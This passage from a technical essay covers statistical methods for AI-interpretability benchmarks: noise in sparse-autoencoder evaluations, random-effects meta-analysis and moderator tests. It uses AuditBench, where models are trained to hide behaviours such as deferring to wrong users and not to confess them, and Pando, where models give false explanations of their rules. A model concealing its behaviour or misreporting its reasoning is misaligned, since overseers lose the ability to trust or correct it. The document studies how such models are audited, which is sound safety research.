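Deviations in the same direction therefore accumulate instead of counting as separate evidence. On results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error of a score by 10% on one reading-comprehension test and by a factor of 3.05 on another. With three times the standard error, a test gives about as much information as one with a ninth as many independent questions. Steering benchmarks often put many topics into a few prompt templates, and probing datasets may contain many sentences from one document, so both need the same correction for clustering. The bootstrap equivalent is to resample whole clusters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases.

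Later work has made these methods easier to use. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) showed that a single random-effects model reproduces Miller's paired and clustered errors for two models and extends them to any number of models. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that applies such methods to evaluation results.

Small test sets remain a problem. Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which makes the mean approximately normal when there are many items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on simulated datasets of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracies. Even at 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, as were cluster-corrected intervals on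 small clustered datasets.

The failure is worst when measured accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly has an estimated standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula that still gives sensible results in these cases, or a simple Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. For 20 out of 20, both intervals run from about 84% to roughly 100%.

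A precision-weighted meta-analysis would give infinite weight to any task with a standard error of zero. The Bayesian approach avoids this when extended to paired comparisons, where each item has four possible outcomes: both right, only the method right, only the baseline right, or both wrong. Suppose we treat all combinations of the four probabilities as equally likely at the start, and then the method and the baseline both answer 20 out of 20 items correctly. The estimated effect is still zero, but its standard deviation is 5.8 points, which is a much more reasonable figure to enter for such a task.

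### What five reruns of one SAE showed

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin measured several of these sources of noise in SAEBench. The first experiment ran each test five times on the same trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with a different random seed each time. Any difference between a test's five scores was therefore evaluation noise.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation over five runs | Smallest reliable difference |
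|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

The last column is the gap that two SAEs, each scored once, must exceed before the difference is significant at the 5% level. It equals t × s × √2. Here s is the standard deviation over the reruns, and √2 appears because both scores are noisy. The multiplier t is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s. The threshold is therefore about 3.9 times s. Averaging more runs per SAE lowers it. By the same formula, the threshold is about 2.3 times s with three runs and 1.5 times s with five. (Chanin gives 1.6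 and 1.0, which do not follow from the formula.)

These thresholds do not transfer well to other SAEs. Chanin mentions differences in noise of up to about a factor of two, but the full results show larger differences. For spurious correlation removal with 500 features, the standard deviation was 0.007 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2.

They don't apply to single tasks either. The first two rows are averages over the 113 datasets collected by Kantamneni and colleagues. If the errors on different datasets are independent, a standard deviation of 0.002 in the average corresponds to about 0.02, or two percentage points, on one dataset. That is enough to produce a visible spread between tasks.

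Rerunning the evaluation also misses the noise from training. To measure that noise, Chanin took a Matryoshka SAE, whose dictionary contains smaller dictionaries nested inside it, and trained four variants that differed in one setting. Each variant was trained from three seeds and scored at several points during training. Only seven of 34 metrics showed a clear signal, meaning that differences between variants made up more than 20% of the variance, a share that pure noise would produce less than once in a thousand times. Four of the seven measure basic properties, such as how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations. On the five-dataset probing test with one feature, 71% of the variance came from the training seed and only 5% from the variant.

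This was a hard test, since the four variants were very similar and there may have been little difference for a metric to find. Three seeds are also the bare minimum for such an analysis. But many SAE papers report small changes of this kind. Most studies train only one SAE and use it for every task, so they can't separate training noise from heterogeneity. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs that differed only in their seed shared only about 30% of their features. A retrained SAE might well do better on some tasks and worse on others, and with only one SAE this looks the same as a method that suits some tasks more than others.

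### Repeatable scores that measure the wrong thing

A metric can have low noise without measuring what its users want. Scores on two SAEBench metrics got worse as SAEs trained for longer. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe that relies on a misleading cue, such as gender when classifying professions, and measures how much deleting the SAE features linked to that cue improves the probe. At its standard setting of 10 features, the score fell during training for two of four SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features most important to one class and checks whether this degrades the probe for that class more than the probes for other classes. With 50 or more features deleted, the score fell for all four SAEs.

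With 500 features, targeted probe perturbation is nevertheless quite repeatable. Its standard deviation across reruns is under 3% of its mean, and the same Matryoshka variant scored best with all three training seeds. More runs would only make an analyst more confident in a ranking that probably has little to do with quality.

Other checks found similar problems. Chanin built an SAE that was perfect by construction for artificial activations with known features, yet it scored below 11 of 35 ordinary trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. Shuffling the output half of an SAE, so that its features no longer pointed in the right directions, did not change its probing scores, because those tests never use that half.

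Such a metric can create false variation between tasks. When Chanin changed how often, and how variably, the features occurred in artificial data, the rank correlation between spurious correlation removal and the SAEs' true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. These figures are rough because they come from only five SAEs per dataset. But if real tasks differ in the same way, an SAE that represents the concepts better on every task would score higher on only some of them. The analyst would find a large τ, and subtracting sampling error could not remove it because the differences in scores would be real and repeatable. Detecting this problem takes a test with a known answer, such as artificial data, a deliberately broken SAE or a score that should rise with training.

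### Pipeline settings in automated interpretability

Automated interpretability scores show how much arbitrary settings can matter. A language model looks at texts that activate an SAE feature and writes a short explanation of it. A second model uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active, and the score measures how well it does. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE features from two models, changing one part of this process at a time. They used four collections of text, five random draws of example texts, two models to write the explanations, three rewordings of each explanation and three SAE architectures. The table breaks down the resulting variance for the smaller model, Pythia-160M.

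| Score | Text collection | Random draw | Explaining model | Rewording | SAE architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (predict activation strengths) | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Detection (pick the texts that activate the feature) | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Fuzzing (check highlighted words) | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Purity (check that strong activations fit the concept) | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |

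For the larger model, Apertus-8B, the architecture's share reached 15% on detection and was 3% or less on the other scores. The random draw is the most worrying source of noise because nobody would expect it to matter. Van der Ben and colleagues say that mean scores are stable under most conditions, but the mean simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to +0.52 over the five draws. The three architectures, compared on one draw, ranged only from 0.60 to 0.76. For one feature, the five explanations were nearly identical, yet the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to +0.73. Such similar explanations can hardly account for that range, so the noise probably comes from the texts used for scoring.

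The percentages are not general facts about SAEs, because they leave out the variance between features and depend on how far the researchers changed each setting. The text collections ranged from general web pages to source code, and a feature that responds to ordinary prose may really be less interpretable on code. In that case, the text collection is a possible moderator rather than a source of noise.

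For a benchmark of effects, the shares may also overstate the problem, because a draw that lowers the scores of two SAEs equally does not change the difference between them. The relevant noise is how much the effect changes from draw to draw. To measure it, researchers should score the method and the baseline on the same draws and compute the effect within each one. If a study scores its new SAE on one draw and takes the baseline's score from an earlier paper, its effect estimate includes the full noise.

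Some of the noise can come from the judge. Chanin reran a similar interpretability score on the same features each time, which leaves mainly the noise from the language models. On the main SAE the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002, but on another it stayed at 0.003. Repetition reveals only random noise, not a consistent error such as a judge's bias toward longer explanations.

### Repeated runs are not extra tasks

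Reruns are useful for measuring noise, but counting them as extra tasks makes the mean look far more certain than it is. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) demonstrate this by simulating 20 runs of an AI agent on each of 20 tasks, with each task's success rate drawn at random between 0 and 1. The mean success rate was 0.4825. Its standard error is 0.025 if the 400 runs are treated as independent, but 0.073, almost three times as large, if the analysis accounts for the grouping of runs by task.

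The correct formula for M tasks with N runs each is

SE² = (τ² + v/N) / M,

where τ is here the standard deviation of the true success rates between tasks and v is the average variance of a single run. More runs reduce only the second term. In this example, even an unlimited number of runs on the same 20 tasks would bring the standard error down only to about 0.071. The same 400 runs spread over 80 tasks of the same kind would bring it to about 0.04.

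This reasoning applies if the 20 tasks represent a wider population. Someone interested only in the success rate on these 20 tasks can leave out τ² and get a standard error of 0.020. The pooled figure of 0.025 is therefore wrong for both purposes. Milletarì and Kundu add that their formula assumes the tasks are drawn independently, and that more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative selection of tasks.

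The same formula holds for effects, with τ as the heterogeneity and v as the variance of the effect in a single run. Each task should enter the meta-analysis once, with its effect averaged over the runs and a standard error that covers all sources of noise. Results for one dataset at several layers, SAE sizes or prompt wordings still count as one task.

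## Estimating how much the true effect varies between tasks

Subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance gives τ when every task has the same standard error. Most benchmarks need more general formulas, and every estimate of τ needs a measure of its uncertainty. AuditBench is a good worked example because its white-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, have an average effect of almost exactly zero, and Sheshadri and colleagues report a breakdown of that average.

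### How AuditBench works

All 56 main models start from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Sheshadri and colleagues crossed two ways of instilling a behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it, so each of the 14 behaviours appears in four models.

To instil a behaviour through documents, they trained the model on 40,000 invented texts about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown that behaviour. To instil it through transcripts, they used 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Many of the resulting models confessed too easily to be useful. In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the document models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript models on about 9%.

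The first remedy was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on conversations from which another model had removed the confession. The second, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say, and it produced models that confessed less often.

The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questions the target model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then lists ten guesses. A classifier decides whether any of them matches the hidden behaviour. The default agent, which serves as the baseline, can only chat with the target and set its system prompt. Each combination of model and tool gets 16 runs.

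Anyone reanalysing AuditBench should use the corrected results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that about 11% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been, which trained some models to generate user turns. They fixed the data, retrained the KTO models and reran the experiments. The default agent's overall success rate is 35.5% in the corrected paper and about 37% in the March summary.

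### Four effects and the Q statistic

The published white-box results are averages over five tools, given separately for each training configuration. (For the transcript models with SFT, the paper prints "34.4% vs. 33.5%" without labels. It puts the tool first in its other comparisons of this form, so the effect is probably +0.9 points. The opposite sign would hardly change anything below.)

| Configuration | Effect (points) | Standard error | Contribution to Q |
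|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, SFT | +6.7 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Transcripts, SFT | +0.9 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| Documents, KTO | −3.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Transcripts, KTO | −3.8 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

The standard errors come from the number of runs. Each configuration has 14 models, which makes 14 × 16 = 224 default runs and five times as many white-box runs. For the document models with SFT, the standard error is

√(0.402 × 0.598/224 + 0.469 × 0.531/1120) = 0.036,

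or 3.6 points. The other three come to about 3.5, so 3.5 serves for all four here. The mean effect is then just the ordinary average, +0.1 points.

Cochran's Q measures whether the effects are further from their mean than sampling error would put them:

Q = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − M)², with wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²,

where yᵢ is the effect on task i and M is the precision-weighted mean. Each term is a squared distance from the mean in units of standard errors. If all k tasks have the same true effect, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, and its average value is k − 1. Here Q is 5.9 against an expected 3, and p is about 0.12.

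That is weak evidence of variation, but not evidence that the effects are uniform, because with four configurations the test often misses real variation. If the true effects varied with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, Q would reach significance at the 5% level only about a quarter of the time. Some analysts use a looser threshold for this reason. *Sorting the mind*, a protocol for a meta-analysis of nerve stimulation, sets it at 0.10.

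### Tau, I-squared and the range for a new task

The DerSimonian–Laird estimator converts the excess of Q over its expected value into a variance:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / C, with C = Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ.

If the result is negative, τ² is set to zero. For AuditBench, C is 3/3.5² = 0.245, so τ² is (5.9 − 3)/0.245 = 11.9 and τ is 3.4 points. Because the standard errors are equal, subtracting the sampling variance of 12.25 from the observed variance of 24.1 gives the same answer.

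I-squared is the share of the observed variation that is not sampling error:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q = 2.9/5.9 = 49%.

Under the random-effects model, the standard error of the mean is √((3.5² + 3.4²)/4) = 2.5 points, and the ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from −4.7 to +4.9. The estimated mean is close to zero but not precise enough to rule out an average gain of three or four points.

A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect on a new task is likely to fall:

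M ± t × √(τ² + SE_M²),

where SE_M is the standard error of the mean and t comes from a t distribution. With k − 2 = 2 degrees of freedom, t is 4.30 and the interval is 0.1 ± 18.2 points. With k − 1 degrees of freedom, t is 3.18 and the interval is ± 13.5. Published practice varies. *Effectiveness of current psychological interventions to improve emotion regulation in youth* uses k − 2, and *Atherogenic lipid indices and diabetic retinopathy in type 2 diabetes* uses k − 1. The choice hardly matters with 50 tasks but it matters a good deal with four. If we knew τ and the mean's standard error exactly, t would be 1.96 and the interval would be only ± 8.3, so more than half of the width comes from having so few configurations.

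We can also calculate the uncertainty in τ directly, usually with the Q-profile method. This method recalculates Q with weights 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²) for different values of τ and keeps the values for which Q falls between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the chi-squared distribution. With three degrees of freedom, those percentiles are 0.22 and 9.35. The 95% interval for τ in AuditBench is 0 to 18 points.

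This interval is so wide that we can conclude very little from the four configurations about how much the effect varies. The white-box tools might have the same effect in every configuration, or they might help by 15 points in one and hurt by 15 in another. We describe the result as a null average with suggestive variation. Both SFT effects are positive and both KTO effects are negative, a pattern that needs its own test.

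### What the run-level errors leave out

The standard error of 3.5 assumes that the 224 default runs in a configuration are independent draws with one success rate. They are 16 runs on each of 14 models, and success rates differ greatly between models. As with the simulated agent runs of Milletarì and Kundu, the standard error is therefore too large for conclusions about these particular models and too small for conclusions about models in general.

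The published averages are not enough to calculate either correct figure, but rough values show how much the two could differ. If the success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance from rerunning the agent on the same models would be a third smaller, and the standard error would be about 2.9 points. If differences between individual models also typically shifted the effect by 20 points, then with 14 models per configuration they would contribute another 20/√14 = 5.3 points of error. Combined in quadrature, the two give a standard error of 6.1 points.

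| What the standard error covers | Standard error | Q | p | τ | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New runs on the same models | 2.9 | 8.6 | 0.035 | 4.0 | 65% |
| All runs pooled, ignoring models | 3.5 | 5.9 | 0.12 | 3.4 | 49% |
| New runs on newly trained models | 6.1 | 1.9 | 0.58 | 0 | 0% |

The measured effects are the same in every row, but the variation between configurations is significant, suggestive or absent depending on the standard error. A shift of 20 points is plausible. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised the agent's success on one document model from 0 of 16 runs to 14 of 16. The estimate of zero in the last row is weak evidence that the true effect is constant. *Systematic reviews and the Journal of Antimicrobial Chemotherapy* warns that an apparent absence of heterogeneity gives false reassurance when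 there are few studies, because the method then estimates heterogeneity poorly.

Other sources of error are harder to put a number on:

- **Shared tool output.** For SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens (which reads off the words a model is leaning towards at a middle layer), the agent receives an analysis of 50 fixed prompts. If every run on a model uses the same saved analysis, 16 runs cannot reveal how much the tool's output would change if someone generated it again.
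- **Tuning.** Sheshadri and colleagues chose the tools' settings on 12 of the 28 SFT models and on no KTO models. This may have improved the SFT effects a little, and would then account for part of the difference between configurations.
- **Weak behaviours.** If a model hardly shows its hidden behaviour, no tool has much to find. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that all the Llama models show their behaviours more than untrained Llama does. But they also released versions built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, and Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found that only 7 of 13 of these passed a preregistered check that the behaviour was clearly present.

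### An average over tools as well as tasks

The white-box average also combines five different methods. With one of them, honesty steering, the agent succeeded 22.3% of the time, 13.2 percentage points below the default agent (standard error 2.1). Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that honesty-steered models often admit to faults they do not have, so the agent follows false leads.

Since all five tools together average about +0.1 points, the other four must average

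(5 × 0.1 + 13.2)/4 = +3.4 points.

The run-level standard error of this figure is 1.8 points, and almost all of that comes from the default runs, which the four tools share. The gain probably differs between tools. Sheshadri and colleagues report little benefit from SAEs or the logit lens on any type of model. If those two gave no gain, the other two, activation oracles and a second kind of steering (towards the answers a model gives when its reply begins with a confession), would average about 7 points above the default.

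The analysis should estimate a separate effect for each tool, because an auditor chooses particular tools and can't use an average of five. Removing the worst tool after seeing the results would still be a poor way to defend white-box tools as a group.

Averages well above zero need the same scrutiny. The best tool in AuditBench has an auxiliary model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, 22.5 points above the default. On the document models it reached 86.6% with SFT and 82.6% with KTO, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the transcript models.

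### Large effects that cancel out

Petri, an automated auditing program from Anthropic, shows how much an average over behaviours can hide. It converses with the target model using a list of 106 scenarios. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it on every model in advance and gave the investigator agent the 50 most worrying or bizarre transcripts.

| Behaviour | Success with Petri | Default agent | Effect (points) | Standard error |
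|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 behaviours | 30.9% | 35.5% | −4.6 | 2.2 |
| Deferring to users who are wrong | 41 of 64 | 17 of 64 | +37.5 | 8.2 |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 37 of 64 | 60 of 64 | −35.9 | 6.9 |

Each row for a single behaviour combines 16 runs on each of four models. For the first, the standard error is

√(0.641 × 0.359/64 + 0.266 × 0.734/64) = 0.082.

The two effects differ by 73 points, with a standard error of 10.7. These behaviours were singled out in the paper because their results were striking, so comparing them overstates the usual difference. Even so, chance is not a good explanation, because if all 14 behaviours had the same true effect, sampling error would put the highest and lowest measured effects only about 28 points apart on average.

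These numbers give a lower limit on the variation. The effects for the two behaviours almost cancel, so the other twelve must average −5.5 points for the overall effect to be −4.6. The spread is smallest if all twelve have exactly that effect, and even then the 14 measured effects have a standard deviation of 14.6 points. Subtracting a typical sampling variance of 8.3² from 14.6² leaves about 12², so τ is at least about 12 points.

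Petri's effect therefore varies much more between behaviours than the white-box tools' effects seem to vary between training configurations. Sheshadri and colleagues offer a reason for each of the two large effects. Petri's long conversations suit deference, which shows up over several turns. For animal welfare, the default agent already finds the behaviour almost every time, while an agent with Petri's transcripts relies on them too much and explores less on its own.

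All the runs on a model used the same saved transcripts, so the standard errors account for variation between runs of the agent but not between runs of Petri. Another run of Petri might have found the animal-welfare behaviour.

### Why I-squared is not an amount

If every task has a similar standard error, I-squared is approximately

τ² / (τ² + SE²).

I-squared depends on the size of the test set as well as on the method. Suppose that τ for the white-box tools is exactly 3.4 points. With 16 runs per model, the standard error is 3.5 points and I-squared is 49%. If the true effects stayed the same, four runs per model would give a standard error of 7 points and an I-squared of about 19%, while 64 runs would give a standard error of 1.75 points and an I-squared of about 79%.

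A method that always works can also have a high I-squared. Suppose the true effects average +40 points with a τ of 3, and each task's estimate has a standard error of 0.7. I-squared is then 95%, even though nearly all tasks gain between 34 and 46 points. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* makes the same point about medicine, where an I-squared of 90% could describe a treatment that helps everywhere or one that helps some patients and harms others.

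*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing a language model ten example inputs with their correct answers helps it with scientific calculations. In each of the 60 tasks, the model must work out a hidden quantity and then apply a textbook law. For instance, it might infer a cooling rate from temperature readings and use it to predict when an object will reach 30°C. GPT-5.2 attempted each task 50 times with the examples and 50 times without them. The effect is the accuracy with examples minus the accuracy without them.

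Jang and colleagues pooled the 12 tasks in each subject with the DerSimonian–Laird method. The mean effect was −5.3 points (p = 0.24) in chemistry and +13.1 points (p = 0.033) in geoscience. I-squared was 95% in both subjects, but the published means, intervals and p-values imply a τ of about 14 points for chemistry and 20 for geoscience. The I-squared values match because the ratio of real variation to noise is similar in the two subjects.

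For chemistry, I-squared shows that the null average is not just noise, but explaining the average requires looking at individual tasks. Examples raised accuracy on an electrode voltage problem from 12% to 78%. They lowered it from 100% to 44% on another electrochemistry problem, and from 78% to 22% on a chemical equilibrium problem. Accuracy did not change on four of the 12 tasks.

Jang and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to a change of strategy. When given examples, the model fits a pattern to the numbers instead of recalling the relevant law. This lowers accuracy on tasks where the model already applied the law well, and can raise it on tasks where the model applied the law wrongly.

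Labels such as "low" and "high" heterogeneity add to the confusion. *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I² in Meta-Analysis* notes that the I-squared bands in the standard medical handbook overlap (30–60% and 50–90%, for example) and that the inventors of I-squared warned against using them as decision rules. It recommends reporting τ and a prediction interval alongside I-squared. When a benchmark is scored in percentage points, τ is too, so readers can compare it directly with the smallest gain worth having.

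### Better estimators for tau and the mean

DerSimonian–Laird is easy to calculate by hand, but it can be badly wrong when some tasks are much more precise than others. In the chemistry results, three tasks have 100% accuracy both with and without examples, so their standard errors would be zero without a correction. A common correction adds half a success and half a failure to each score, but these three tasks then carry about two thirds of the total weight in Q. All three have an effect of zero, which makes the typical effect look close to zero and the variation look small.

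Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) largely avoids this by including τ in the weights. It solves

τ² = Σ wᵢ²((yᵢ − M)² − SEᵢ²) / Σwᵢ² + 1/Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²).

Since τ appears on both sides of the equation, the software starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until τ stops changing. The first term is a weighted average of the excess squared distances from the mean. The second corrects for using the estimated mean M, which tends to be closer to the data than the true mean is. When all the standard errors are equal, as in the AuditBench example, REML and DerSimonian–Laird agree.

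The Hartung–Knapp method deals with the confidence interval for the mean. It replaces the usual standard error with

SE_HK = √( Σwᵢ(yᵢ − M)² / ((k − 1) Σwᵢ) ),

using the REML weights, and multiplies it by a t value with k − 1 degrees of freedom instead of 1.96. It therefore allows for the uncertainty in τ, which the ordinary interval ignores. For AuditBench the standard error stays at 2.5 points, but the 95% interval for the mean widens from about ± 4.8 to ± 7.8.

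Applying both methods to Jang and colleagues' published results for individual tasks changes two things. All figures are in points, and the new ones use the half-success correction.

| Subject | τ, DerSimonian–Laird | 95% interval for the mean | τ, REML | 95% interval, REML with Hartung–Knapp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 10 | −19.0 to −6.6 | 18 | −26.7 to −2.5 |
| Chemistry | 14 | −14.1 to +3.5 | 32 | −26.7 to +14.8 |
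| Geoscience | 20 | +1.0 to +25.2 | 27 | −4.2 to +30.6 |

REML more than doubles the estimate of τ for chemistry, which becomes the most variable of the three subjects. The average gain in geoscience is no longer significant (p ≈ 0.12), whereas the paper's simplest test, which counts individual trials and ignores their grouping into tasks, gave p < 0.001. The average loss in economics remains significant under every method. Jang and colleagues also found gains in geoscience with three other models, which is further evidence for an effect on these 12 tasks. It is weaker evidence for an effect on other geoscience tasks, because all four models answered the same ones.

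Medical researchers have been moving in the same direction. *Effectiveness of SGLT2 inhibitors, incretin-based therapies, and finerenone on cardiorenal outcomes* cites handbook advice that DerSimonian–Laird tends to underestimate the variation between studies and can make confidence intervals too narrow. It also notes that Hartung–Knapp intervals can be very wide when there are few studies and are occasionally too narrow when the estimated τ is zero.

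The second problem would arise if the four AuditBench effects had happened to be +1.0, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.7, each with a standard error of 3.5. The Hartung–Knapp interval for the mean would be only ± 1.3 points, compared with ± 3.4 for the ordinary one. Four noisy results that agree by luck should not produce such a narrow interval. *Endoscopic ultrasound-guided versus percutaneous transhepatic gallbladder drainage in surgically high-risk patients* uses a modified version that never lets the standard error fall below the ordinary one. Here it would give ± 5.6 points.

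For most benchmarks, REML with the modified Hartung–Knapp interval is a sensible default. If DerSimonian–Laird gives a very different τ, a few tasks with tiny standard errors are probably dominating the estimate, and the analyst should look at them.

### Are the tasks a sample of anything?

These formulas come from a random-effects model, which benchmarks may not fit. The model treats tasks as exchangeable, meaning that there is no reason in advance to expect a larger effect on one than on another. It usually also assumes that the true effects are normally distributed. But benchmark designers often know that some tasks are easier than others, and they have no reason to expect a normal distribution.

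The 60 tasks of Jang and colleagues lend the objection some support. Their average effect is null, at −1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −7.3 to +4.5. Treating the tasks as equally precise gives a τ of about 22 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 19 to 27. Sixty tasks are clearly enough to establish large variation, whereas four configurations were not. But the effects are far from normally distributed. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread would put about 20 of the 60 within ten points of zero, but 40 fall in that range, including 18 that are exactly zero. A few tasks gained or lost more than 50 points.

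These departures from normality matter more for the confidence interval for τ and the prediction interval than for the estimates of τ and the mean. τ describes how widely the effects are spread whether or not they are normally distributed, and simulations have found that both estimates are fairly robust to non-normality. The 95% prediction interval for a new science task runs from about −46 to +44 points. It contains 55 of the 60 measured effects, close to the nominal 95%, but it is a poor guide to what to expect because most tasks hardly change and a few change enormously. With this many tasks, a plot of all the effects is more informative than the interval.

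Exchangeability requires only that the analyst cannot tell beforehand which tasks will have the larger effects, even if the tasks are not alike. If the analyst can tell, they can add the known difference to the model as a moderator, so that τ measures the variation that remains. Subject is an obvious candidate here because examples lowered average accuracy in economics and raised it in geoscience.

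The objection is strongest for the four AuditBench configurations. Sheshadri and colleagues chose them to cover every combination of two training factors, so they are not a sample from a larger set, and a prediction for "a fifth configuration" has no clear meaning. They also say that nobody knows which configuration best resembles the frontier models that auditors will have to examine. A better analysis would treat each of the 56 models as a task, with the two training factors as moderators and a term for behaviours, since each behaviour appears four times. It would have far more data for estimating τ, and auditors could use its prediction for a new hidden behaviour.

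## Testing what explains the variation

In AuditBench, the white-box tools had positive average effects on models trained with SFT not to confess and negative ones on models trained with KTO. The training method may therefore be a moderator. To support that claim, an analyst needs a test showing that noise alone is unlikely to produce such a gap. They also need reasons to think the training method is responsible, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

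### Subgroup tests and meta-regression

The simplest test averages the effects within each of two task families and compares the averages:

z = (M_A − M_B) / √(SE_A² + SE_B²),

where M_A and M_B are the mean effects in families A and B, and SE_A and SE_B are their standard errors.

Researchers often compare significance levels instead of testing the difference between effects. Suppose a probe gains 6 points on legal texts and 3 points on medical texts, each with a standard error of 2.5. The difference is 3 points with a standard error of 3.5 (z = 0.85), so the probe may well help equally on both. A researcher who compared significance levels could conclude that the probe works only on legal texts, because only the legal gain is significant (z = 2.4, versus 1.2 for medical texts).

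Meta-regression extends the comparison to any number of families and to moderators measured on a scale. The model is

yᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ,

where yᵢ is the measured effect on task i, xᵢ is the moderator and eᵢ is sampling error. The term uᵢ is the part of the true effect that the moderator leaves unexplained, and its standard deviation is the residual τ. With two families, x is 0 for one and 1 for the other, so β₁ is the difference between them. If x is text length in words, β₁ is the change in the effect per extra word.

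The usual measure of how much a moderator explains is the fall in τ²:

R² = 1 − τ²_residual / τ²_total.

If τ falls from 10 points to 6, R² is 1 − 36/100 = 64%, but the true effects still vary with a standard deviation of 6 points among tasks with the same moderator value.

### The test on AuditBench

The four published white-box effects are +6.7 and +0.9 points for the SFT models and −3.5 and −3.8 for the KTO models, each with a standard error of about 3.5. There are three ways to divide four results into two pairs:

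| Split | Means of the two pairs | Difference | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT against KTO | +3.8, −3.7 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| Documents against transcripts | +1.6, −1.5 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| Documents-SFT and transcripts-KTO against the other two | +1.5, −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.43 |

The last row tests whether the gap between SFT and KTO differs between document and transcript models. The squares of the three z values add up to the Q of 5.9 calculated earlier, and the SFT–KTO split accounts for 4.5 of it. The remaining 1.4 is less than the 2 that sampling error alone would produce on average, so the residual τ is zero and R² is 100%.

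Four results are too few to support such a strong claim. If τ were 3.4 points and the split had nothing to do with the effects, the estimate of the residual τ would still be zero about 40% of the time. The p-value of 0.03 is also too low, because it was calculated as if the residual τ were known to be zero. The modified Hartung–Knapp method, with only two degrees of freedom left, gives p = 0.17. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels and repeats the analysis, could not give a p-value below 1/3 here, because only three splits are possible.

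The result also depends on the sign of one effect and the choice of standard error. If the ambiguous transcript-SFT effect is −0.9 instead of +0.9, z falls to 1.9. Using the standard error for new runs on the same models (2.9), z is 2.6, but using the rough standard error for newly trained models (6.1), it is 1.2.

With results for the 56 individual models, an analyst could calculate the SFT–KTO gap in the tools' effect for each behaviour and average the 14 gaps. This cancels anything that makes a behaviour generally easy or hard for white-box tools. Repeating the test on the eight behaviours that were not used to tune the tools would show whether the tuning causes the gap.

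A factor moderates a tool's effect if it changes the gap between the tool's score and the default agent's. In their March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that the influence of training method on how hard models are to audit probably reflects "fundamental properties of the training configurations". If KTO lowered the success rates of the default agent and the tools equally, the models would be harder to audit but the tools' effect would be unchanged. In the corrected results, the default agent succeeds about 37% of the time on SFT models and 34% on KTO models, so KTO hardly affects the baseline. But on transcript models trained with KTO, nine of the 12 tools do worse than the default agent and none beats it by more than 2.1 points. KTO may therefore weaken many auditing tools, including black-box ones, at least on transcript models.

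### Pando and the quality of explanations

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing a moderator in advance and building enough models at each level. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pando* for the quality of a model's explanations. They suspected that white-box tools sometimes look useful only because the baseline doesn't include asking the model to explain itself, a problem they call the elicitation confounder.

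The experiment used 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, each fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions using a hidden rule. In one scenario, the question is whether to buy a car, given ten fields such as brand, colour and price. Each model's rule is a randomly drawn decision tree that uses between one and four of the fields. A third of the models learned to give the true reasons for their answers, a third learned only to answer, and a third learned to give reasons from a false rule that shares no fields with the true one.

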